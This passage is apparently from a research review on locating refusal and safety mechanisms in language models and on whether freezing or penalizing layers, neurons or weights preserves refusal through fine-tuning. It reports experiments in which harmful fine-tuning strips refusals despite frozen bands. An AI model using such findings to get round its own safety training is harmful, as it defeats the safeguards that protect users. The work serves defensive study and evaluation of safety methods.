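where $M$ is the set of penalized layers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. No weights are frozen. Because the penalty applies to the residual stream, it also discourages changes in earlier layers that would shift the stream along $s_l$, which freezing a band can't do.

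| Model | Penalized layers | Original unsafe rate | After fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20–26 | 10.0% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15–19 | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15–23 | 13.3% | 25.3% | 19.3% |

Penalizing the chosen layers was enough in the 7B model. In the 3B model, penalizing layers 20 to 26 reduced their movement along the safety direction almost to zero, but the layers above moved as much as before and the model stayed nearly as unsafe. Only a penalty over 14 layers brought the unsafe rate back to 10.0%. Penalizing just layers 20 and 21 made the next five layers move 2.8 times as far as they had without a penalty. Training on harmless data was apparently enough to push the change into unprotected layers, even with nobody trying to get around the protection.

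These comparisons may be noisier than they look. With the same 14 layers penalized, penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gave unsafe rates of 7.7%, 18.0% and 10.0%, respectively. There is no obvious reason for the middle strength to work worst. Judging the same answers repeatedly changed the rate by only about half a percentage point, so most of the variation probably comes from training, and each configuration was trained only once. The gap between the two choices of layers in the 3B model is no larger than this variation.

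The penalty also worked differently in the two models. The 7B model went back to responding to most harmful requests without a thinking trace, and when it did produce one, the answer was harmful about as often as before. Its safety recovered largely because it stopped responding to these requests in the style it had been trained to use.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Recognition and decision may differ in their position in the text as well as in their layer. Research in 2024 found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, and many researchers took this direction to represent harmfulness too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argued that these are two directions. (This is a different team from the Zhao, Li and colleagues who traced safety to early layers.)

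Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed template text. At each position, they found the centre of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and the centre for harmless requests that it answered. They then examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The activations for these mistakes clustered with those for requests of the same harmfulness at the end of the request, but with those for requests that had received the same treatment at the end of the prompt. For example, a harmful request that the model answered was grouped with other harmful requests at the first position and with answered harmless requests a few tokens later.

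Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the directions mean different things. A question was therefore added to the end of each request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a request about baking a cake changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

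That shows that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word that a refusal direction would favour. In another example from the authors' slides, about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". In a discussion under the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked whether a direction that produces the word "No" mediates refusal. The authors replied that its effect may be shallow, directly prompting refusal words without any broader concept of declining.

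### How far apart the directions are

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, but later work suggests that the value depends heavily on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed it at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It peaks near layer 12 and falls over layers 20 to 28, with the directions almost perpendicular at layer 27. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and the same general structure in five model families. To train the two directions to act together, they chose layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen, where the directions were most clearly separated.

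The cosine between the two directions peaks near layer 12, at the upper end of Li and colleagues' band for the closely related Llama-3-8B. This makes a middle band hard to interpret. Where the directions nearly coincide, a difference between harmful and harmless prompts could reflect recognition, refusal or both, and the size of that difference doesn't show which. The choice of prompts may also explain the high cosine. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, read at different tokens, so any difference in topic or style between the two sets contributes to both directions.

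A direction that becomes distinct in late layers may originate earlier, because what a layer adds to the residual stream persists. Still, if refusal becomes distinct only above layer 20, a developer who freezes layers 6 to 12 leaves much of the computation behind refusal open to change during training.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested when harm recognition and refusal arise in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer also releases versions from earlier stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and after safety training it still had a cosine of about 0.76 with its earlier form. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction the same method found in the pretrained model. Matched unrelated directions rarely exceed 0.07, so pretraining leaves a weak precursor of refusal,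 but later training produces most of it.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared refusal with moral judgment at the token where the answer begins and found cosines of 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. Activations at that token vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can easily reach a cosine of 0.4 by chance. The results are evidence against a close link between refusal and moral judgment, but they don't show that training separated them. Refusal depended on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3, while in Llama it seemed to draw on broader moral content.

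Recognition sometimes weakens too when refusal fails. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness. Gemma-4-31B, a much larger model than most in this literature, answered 12 of them in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form. As the wording softened, the harmfulness reading at the end of the request fell, and so did the refusal reading. In these cases the model complied at least partly because the request registered as less harmful, and protecting the refusal mechanism would not help with a request that doesn't trigger it.

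### After harmful training and before safety training

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberately training a model to comply with harmful requests had little effect on how it represents harmfulness internally. Lee and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, on six chat models from four families. They fitted a harm probe on each original model, trained the model on 100 harmful examples, and then applied the same probe without refitting it.

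They measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. They took both kinds of prompt from the same collection, which made them harder to tell apart by vocabulary, though a baseline using only word frequencies still scored 0.834 to 0.846. Across the six damaged models and four depths, the old probes scored between 0.750 and 0.995 and beat the baseline in 67 of 72 tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, including runs with fewer harmful examples, they scored between 0.892 and 0.997.

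The ranking of prompts held up better than their scores. With its original cut-off between harmful and harmless, the old probe was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of the 72 tests, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction, often past the cut-off. A model's later layers might also use a cut-off, triggering refusal only when a harm signal is strong enough. If so, a general shift could stop refusals even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it would explain how a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and yet stop refusing the harmful ones.

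Lee and colleagues then fitted new probes on three base models that had never had safety training, and on their safety-trained versions. They gave both models in each pair identical tokens, including the chat template. The base models scored 0.907 to 0.944 and the safety-trained ones 0.946 to 0.976. At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the scores were 0.944 and 0.972. About three-quarters of the safety-trained model's advantage over the top of the word-frequency range was already present in the base model.

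This helps explain why Li and colleagues found no gap between the similarity curves in pretrained models. A probe can detect a difference too small to show in those curves, so safety training may just enlarge, at the token where the answer begins, a distinction the model already had. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

Separability is also a poor guide to where refusal is decided. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no safety training to protect, the probe scored 0.915 at layer 9, 0.944 at layer 14, 0.936 at layer 19 and 0.937 at layer 24. A developer looking for layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts could reasonably pick any of these. Such a layer may hold knowledge from pretraining and have little to do with the decision to refuse. The evidence for Li and colleagues' bands is stronger, because changing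 the weights inside them changed how often the models refused.

The same problem affects checks after training. A developer might freeze a band of layers, fine-tune the model on customer data and then use a harm probe to check that the safety mechanism is intact. After training on 100 harmful examples, Lee and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the harmful test requests, and freezing the layers they had located did not prevent this. The model would still do well on the developer's check if the check considered only how the probe ranked prompts.

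## Whether other methods find the same safety region

A developer who wants to freeze the part of a model that handles safety must first find it. If the location they find depends on the search method or on which harmful requests were used, nobody can be very confident about which weights to freeze.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, by Zongmin Li and colleagues (February 2026), gives three criteria for a "safety region", a set of weights that governs how a model responds to harmful requests. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who located the safety layers.) Changing the region should change the model's safety (reliability) but leave its other abilities alone (locality), and searches using different harmful requests should arrive at the same region (convergent identifiability). Earlier studies had checked the first two criteria to some extent,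 but not the third.

### Four methods and ten datasets

The four methods they tested look for regions of different kinds. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave every single weight a score. One of their two scores, SNIP, estimates how much the model's error on a set of refusals would change if the weight became zero:

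$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|.$$

The other, Wanda, multiplies the size of the weight by the size of the inputs it receives. The safety region is the top few percent of weights.

SafeNeuron scores neurons, defined here as whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, by how far the model's internal representation moves when each one is removed. It keeps the neurons that rank highly for every harmful request in the dataset. SafeLayer, by Li and colleagues, searches for a band of layers. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter to make a model safer, reduces the adapter's rank, and selects the largest 20% of its entries.

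For the weight, neuron and adapter methods, Zongmin Li and colleagues used the original harmful requests plus nine new samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers for safety training. The samples held 128 examples for single weights, 200 for neurons and 2,000 for adapters. Each method therefore produced ten regions per model, and the authors measured their agreement by intersection over union (IoU):

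$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}.$$

Suppose three datasets pointed to layers 6–12, 7–14 and 8–13. All three ranges include the five layers from 8 to 12, and together they cover the nine layers from 6 to 14, so the IoU is 5/9, or 0.56. Adding a dataset can lower the IoU but never raise it. For the first two ranges alone, it would be 6/9, or 0.67.

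The paper also used ordinary instructions to find a "utility region" in the same way, removed it from each safety region, and measured how much the remaining parts overlapped.

| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten regions | IoU without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
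| NLSR | adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | layers | no consistent band | no consistent band |

### How low these overlaps are

Zongmin Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. This conclusion is fair for the exact boundaries, but IoU across ten sets is a strict measure and can be low even when the sets agree a good deal.

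Take SNIP's top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the IoU was 0.29. Let $c$ be the share of each region that all ten have in common. If every other weight appears in only one region, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{c}{c + 10(1-c)},$$

and an IoU of 0.29 means that $c$ is about 0.80. At the opposite extreme, where every other weight appears in nine of the ten regions, $c$ is about 0.31. So somewhere between a third and four-fifths of each region is common to all ten. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common. The ten regions therefore probably share a stable core, with an edge that shifts from one dataset to the next, and the authors themselves mention a rough area without a precise boundary as one possible explanation.

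The drop after removing the utility region is more worrying, because it means that much of the stable core also serves ordinary tasks. If two regions of 100 weights share 60, their IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. If the utility region contains 40 of the shared weights but only five of the other 40 in each region, removing it lowers the IoU to 20/90, or 0.22. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16. A developer who froze only the stable core would also freeze many weights that ordinary tasks use, which could make new tasks harder to learn.

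Some of the differences between methods may come from the scores themselves. Half of the Wanda score is the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so Wanda's regions should overlap more than SNIP's even if neither score tracks safety well. The IoU of 0.01, for NLSR on Mistral-7B, may partly reflect how adapters work. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A),$$

so two adapters can make exactly the same change to a model while having their largest entries in different places. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since NLSR reached 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B.

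The measured overlap depends on the choice of requests. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the overlap outside the utility region seemed to settle as the authors added nine new datasets to the original, and the last one lowered it by only 3.3%. When they added the original dataset last instead, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The nine new datasets came from one collection and had nearly identical average meanings, while the original differed slightly. Apparent convergence may therefore show only that the datasets resemble each other.

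Other datasets in the study each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

### What happened to the layer bands

Only the first of the two stages in the original search by Li and colleagues, the comparison of similarity curves, reproduced. Zongmin Li and colleagues repeated this stage with the original 100 harmful questions and with nine new sets. In all four models, the gap between the curves opened, widened and levelled off at depths close to the published ones. The separation therefore does not depend on the original choice of harmful questions. However, the harmless questions stayed the same, so a general difference in style between harmful and harmless questions could still contribute.

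The second stage sets the ends of the band by scaling the weights and counting how many harmless questions the model refuses. The code for counting refusals was not available, so the authors rebuilt it both by searching for stock refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4 to judge the answers. GPT-4 agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 answers per model, but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model. For Llama-3, the counts during the search differed in size from the published ones. For Phi-3, the search pointed to the last layer, whereas the published band ends at layer 15.

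They then tried two new sets of harmless questions from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Li and colleagues' method relies on one clear peak in the number of refusals at the upper end of the band. Llama-2's curves had several peaks, at layers including 16, 20, 24 and 29, compared with a published upper end of 14. Llama-3's had peaks at 13, 16 and 28, compared with a published 12. Gemma's curve was too smooth to give a precise end even on the original questions, and Phi-3's had no clear minimum on the new ones.

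This casts more doubt on the exact layer numbers than on the idea of a middle region. The mismatch for Llama-2 appeared before anyone had scaled a layer, so it may come from software settings or from what counts as a refusal. The multiple peaks are harder to dismiss, because the method assumes a single continuous band. The authors also tested only the upper end of the band and kept the lower end at its first-stage position. They didn't fine-tune a model with the band frozen, so their results don't show whether an imprecise band protects a model as well as a precise one.

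### Looking for a safety subspace

Training changes many weights together, and safety might depend on certain combinations of changes, so a safety region need not be a set of particular weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such combinations in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They start with the alignment update, the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its pretrained version. For each weight matrix, they find the directions that account for most of this difference. The top $k$ directions form the columns of a matrix $U_k$, and span a subspace that might encode safety. Given a later fine-tuning update $\Delta$, they split it into two parts:

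$$\Delta_{\parallel} = U_k U_k^\top \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\perp} = \Delta - \Delta_{\parallel}.$$

For example, suppose the update is the vector $(3, 4)$ and the subspace is the first axis. The parallel part is $(3, 0)$, which holds 9/25, or 36%, of the update's squared length, and the perpendicular part is $(0, 4)$. The researchers add one part back to the chat model, leave out the other, and test how the model behaves.

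If the subspace were specific to safety, the part of a harmful update inside it should do most of the harm, while the part of a harmless update inside it should do little. Ponkshe and colleagues trained each model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 unsafe examples. Neither update lay disproportionately in the subspace. The parts that did lie there had more effect than equally large parts in random directions, but this was true for both mathematics and harm. They conclude that the subspace contains directions to which the model is generally sensitive.

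Their figures suggest that the effects were not quite equal. In Llama-2-7B, the full harmful update raised the average harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a five-point scale. The top half of the directions reproduced about 52% of that rise, compared with 21–25% for random choices. For mathematics, the top half reproduced 60% of the gain in accuracy and the random choices 50%. Two of the Qwen models show a similarly stronger effect on harm. A developer still couldn't use this difference to separate the two kinds of learning, because the subspace also accounts for much of the gain in mathematics.

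The next test is closer to what a developer would want to do. The researchers trained on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the total, and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones, but it reduced mathematical ability more. General knowledge and refusals of harmless prompts stayed steady in the two models checked, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the result.

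They also compared the main directions of different updates without assuming that the alignment update was the right place to look. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the main directions of two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions respectively, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Since alignment makes a model safer and harmful training undoes this, one might expect those two updates to overlap most. They never did, in any layer of any of the five models.

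The experiment most relevant to placement applied the projection to a single layer at a time. It covered only Qwen2.5-1.5B, at ten layers spread through the network, and found none where harmful learning separated cleanly from mathematics. This is evidence against a layer that deals only with safety. It is less informative about freezing, since a layer can matter for both refusal and mathematics, and freezing it might preserve refusals while making the model somewhat worse at mathematics. The experiment also didn't test a band of six or seven layers together.

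The argument also has a gap, because the method ranks directions by how much the weights changed, and a small change can have a large effect on refusal. Much of the alignment update presumably teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and those changes could dominate the top directions. To address this, the paper repeats the tests on two pretrained models after training them only on safe answers. But the resulting Llama-2-7B still had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the pretrained model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. It had learned so little safety that failing to find a safety subspace in it isn't very informative. A test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, trained with a different method based on preferences between answers, gave the same pattern as the main experiments.

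Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with probes separating such prompts almost perfectly, because a probe needs only one direction in which the two groups differ, and they can differ in one while sharing nearly all their main directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger idea that safety occupies a stable subspace of its own, which developers could protect during further training without affecting anything else.

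### Freezing single weights

Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that a small set of weights could be necessary for refusal. They selected weights with high SNIP scores on refusals and left out those with high scores on ordinary instructions. Removing the selected weights, less than 3% of the total in Llama-2-7B-Chat, made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing the weights with the highest scores on refusals, regardless of their scores on ordinary instructions, cut accuracy to about 35%.

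They also trained probes on individual attention heads. Probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate probes damaged safety less than removing the selected weights did, at the same level of general accuracy. As with layers, probe accuracy was a poor guide to what refusal depended on.

Freezing the safety-critical weights did little to preserve refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse after training on harmless Alpaca examples.

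| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Training on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new pathways around the original mechanism. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't trace such a pathway. It does show that a part of the model can be necessary for refusal before training without being sufficient to preserve refusal during training.

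### Freezing neurons

Li and Kim reported a better result for neurons. They ranked each neuron by how much its activation varied across a set of prompts, weighted by the size of its output weights, and compared its importance for safety and for ordinary tasks. In Llama-2-7B-Chat they classed 1.3% of units as exclusively for safety, 13.3% as exclusively for utility, 14.8% as redundant and 70.6% as "complex", meaning they serve both safety and utility. Removing the 1.3% raised the average rate of non-refusal from 10% to 66% but lowered general accuracy by only 1.3 points.

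These percentages do not measure the same thing as Wei and colleagues' 3%, which counts single weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from a model with preference-based safety training into a version without it recovered over 90% of the safety gain. Those neurons made up 5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Randomly chosen neurons worked significantly less well, even with the same number in each layer, so the effect depended on which neurons were copied as well as on their depth.

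Li and Kim then froze the safety units and the most important 6% of the complex units, together about 7.5% of the model, and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca or on Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. In a second setting they froze all the safety and complex units. They trained the partly frozen models for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) as the ordinary ones, so that they fitted the new data at least as well. The figures below are unsafe rates on the HEx-PHI benchmark, as judged by Llama Guard.

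| Model and data | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 7.5% frozen | All safety and complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

Freezing about 7.5% of the units prevented roughly two-fifths of the rise in Llama-2, but only 11–15% of it in Llama-3. That is a real improvement, though much smaller than the paper's summary suggests. NC State's press release, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, quotes Li as saying that freezing these neurons lets a model "retain the safety characteristics of the original model". That is hard to reconcile with Llama-3's unsafe rate of 51.8% after training on Dolly.

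In the Llama-3 runs, Li and Kim also froze the first 12 transformer blocks to save computation. Those blocks contain nearly all of the layer band that Li and colleagues had identified in the same model, layers 6 to 12. The unsafe rate still rose far above its original level after training on harmless data. This isn't a direct replication, because the data and safety tests differ, but it makes the strong average protection that Li and colleagues reported look less general.

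### Why the two freezing results differ

Part of the explanation may be what each team froze. A neuron in a feed-forward network reads from the residual stream through one row of a matrix $A$ and writes back through one column of a matrix $B$. Ignoring some details, it adds

$$B_{:,j} \, \sigma\!\left(\sum_i A_{ji} x_i\right)$$

to the stream, where $x$ is the input and $\sigma$ a fixed function. If a developer freezes the whole row and column, the neuron responds to a given input exactly as before. If the developer freezes only scattered entries, training can change the neuron's response through the others. Wei and colleagues chose their weights separately within each row, so most neurons would have kept some trainable entries. Li and Kim also ranked units across the whole model, which lets the frozen share vary from layer to layer.

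The difference in training was probably at least as important. Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and looked for refusal phrases in answers to requests from AdvBench. With nothing frozen, Wei and colleagues' model failed to refuse 94% of the requests after training on 100 examples, while Li and Kim's failed to refuse 5.3% after training on the full dataset. Li and Kim's model therefore withstood the full dataset fairly well even without their method. This weakens their argument that their method is more robust because it withstood the full dataset, whereas the earlier one failed after 50 examples. In these experiments, the number of examples is evidently a poor guide to how severely training disrupts a model.

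Li and Kim compared their method with LoRA, which keeps all the original weights fixed, to rule out that their method worked only because it changed less of the model. On Alpaca, 25.2% of the LoRA model's answers received the highest harmfulness score, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning and 4.5% with all safety and complex units frozen. The LoRA figure came from an earlier study, so the settings may differ, but their own LoRA run on Dolly gave the same order. A closer control would freeze the same number of randomly chosen neurons and use identical training. Without that control, comparing neurons with single weights can't settle which is the right unit to protect.

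### Finding a fact and changing it

Research on factual knowledge suggests a more general reason why a located region may be a poor guide to what to freeze. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. They first used causal tracing to find where the model carried each fact. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added random noise to the representation of "Paris" so the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

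Next they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, changing the feed-forward weights of one layer at a time. Facts were not easier to change in layers with a strong tracing effect, though they should have been if tracing identified the best place to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13.

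ROME's average score for edit success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model accumulates in earlier or later layers. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

Changes elsewhere in a model might also override a frozen layer. If a change at layer 5 or layer 20 can replace a fact carried mainly at layer 12, a similar change might replace a refusal even when the weights at layer 12 are frozen. Wei and colleagues' suggestion of new pathways is a version of the same idea.

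Other parts of the result are harder to apply to refusal. ROME searches for a change that produces a chosen false answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim to change refusal. Layers outside a band could override it, but training on customer-service conversations won't necessarily make them do so. Refusal also applies to many kinds of requests, while each of these edits changed one short factual statement. Training a model on harmful answers is closer to the ROME case, because it rewards any change that gets past a refusal.

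Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal to editing success, but that tracing didn't predict which layer would work. For freezing, this favours choosing a band by direct trial, which means fine-tuning the model with each of several candidate bands frozen and comparing how well each preserves refusals. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but only after they had chosen their band by other means.

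## Freezing the located layers while training on harmful examples

Most of the freezing experiments so far used ordinary training data. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues ran a harder test by training on harmful examples. They assume that a provider runs the fine-tuning and decides which weights may change, while a customer supplies harmful data and knows which layers are frozen. Freezing is no defence against someone who has downloaded an open model, because they can train every layer.

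The customer in these experiments gets around a frozen band through ordinary training of the unfrozen layers, so a customer who had never heard of the band would get the same result with the same data.

The six chat models come from four families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B share a pretrained base, OLMo-2 is tested at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the others are Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Before the harmful training, they refused 91–100% of the harmful test requests. A Mistral model was excluded because it refused only 16–18% before that training. Each model was trained three times, with different examples and other random choices, and usually tested on 100 AdvBench requests. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase near the start and reads as fluent text. Llama Guard measures the unsafe rate.

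### Measuring recovery depth

To measure recovery depth, Lee and colleagues ran the original and the damaged model side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's residual stream with the original's for every token of the prompt and for each token of the answer as the model generated it. This method produces whole answers, which the researchers can check for refusals, whereas Guo and colleagues used patching to measure only the scores of likely first words.

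Let $R(l)$ be the refusal rate with a patch at layer $l$, and let $L$ be the last layer. The damaged models refuse almost nothing without a patch, so the recovery depth, the shallowest layer that brings back at least half of the recoverable refusal, is

$$\ell^* = \min \{\, l : R(l) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} R(L) \,\}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmful examples, patching layer 12 gave a refusal rate of 0–5%, patching layer 15 gave 77–91%, and patching layer 18 gave 90–93%. The recovery depth is therefore 15, although the rise may come a layer or two earlier, since layers 13 and 14 were not patched. The recovery depth is still 15 if its definition uses a quarter or three-quarters instead of half.

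A patch might also make the model refuse because foreign activations disrupt it. To check this, the researchers patched in the original model's activations from a different prompt. Activations from a harmless prompt never raised the refusal rate above 10%. Those from another harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals at layers 18 and 23, and 90–95% at layer 27. So recovery depends partly on the particular request in the middle of the network, but by layer 27 activations from almost any harmful request can restore refusal.

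Recovery depth varies considerably between models. In the measurements used to choose which layers to freeze, it averaged layer 15 of 32 in Tulu, 17 of 32 in Llama, 31 of 48 in Qwen and about 39 of 48 in Yi. These depths range from 47% to 81% of the way through the network, and Yi's is too late to call a middle layer. The depth also increased with the amount of harmful data, from layer 12 after five examples to layer 17 after 100 in Llama. A developer who chose a band of layers this way would therefore have to guess how much harmful data it must withstand.

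### From recovery depth to a frozen band

The original model computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is everything up to and including the recovery depth and $g$ is the rest, and it refuses. Harmful training changes both parts, and the damaged model computes $g'(f'(x))$ and complies. Patching the original activations into the damaged model at the recovery depth produces $g'(f(x))$, which refuses at least half as often as the ceiling. The changes in the upper layers therefore can't remove most refusals when those layers receive the original activations. Freezing every layer up to and including the recovery depth guarantees that they receive them.

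The band has to start at the input because a patch at layer 15 replaces the combined result of layers 0 to 15. Recovery at layer 15 therefore shows that the decisive damage is somewhere in those layers, but not which ones.

But this argument has a gap, because the upper part $g'$ comes from training in which the lower layers could change too. Training with those layers frozen will produce some other upper part $g''$, and the patch doesn't show whether $g''(f(x))$ refuses. Hase and colleagues found the same problem with factual knowledge, where the layers that restored a fact were not the best ones for changing it.

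There is also little evidence that recovery depth marks where the original model produces its refusals. When Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction from different parts of four original models, the last layers to write that direction into the residual stream were above the recovery depth in two models and below it in the other two.

### One hundred harmful examples

The next experiment froze each model up to its recovery depth and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples, using LoRA adapters only in the layers above. In Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen layers were 0 to 17, or 18 of 32. Freezing more than half of a model might protect it just by limiting how much can change, so a control froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network (layers 14 to 31 in Llama). The table gives the range over three runs.

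| Model | Frozen band | Refusal, band frozen | Refusal, other end frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, band frozen | Unsafe, other end frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 | 0–1% | 0% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 | 0–3% | 1–4% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 0–2% | 6–7% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 0–1% | 0–2% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
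| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 0% | 2–7% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Explicit refusal disappeared in all six models with the band frozen, just as it did with nothing frozen. In two models, the band may have ended slightly too early to prevent this. In one OLMo-2-7B run without freezing, the recovery depth was layer 18, but the band ended at layer 16. In two of Yi's three reference runs, the recovery depth was layer 40, one layer above the band. But refusal also disappeared in Llama, where the band extended two layers past the recovery depth of 15 in the runs whose damage it was meant to prevent.

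Refusal again ended at 0–1% when the Llama experiment was repeated with full fine-tuning of every layer outside the band, so LoRA isn't responsible either. The partly frozen model fitted the harmful examples as well as the unrestricted one, with a training error of 0.14–0.16 compared with 0.13–0.17. Freezing the upper layers instead made the model fit the examples much less well, with an error of 0.39–0.42, but it refused just as rarely, and 96–98% of its answers were unsafe. Poor learning of harmful examples is therefore not a reliable sign that refusals have survived.

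Lee and colleagues also tested the four bands that Li and colleagues published, in the same four models and with full fine-tuning. As the control for these tests, they froze an equally wide band higher in the network.

| Model | Published band | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, published band frozen | Refusal, higher band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
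| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

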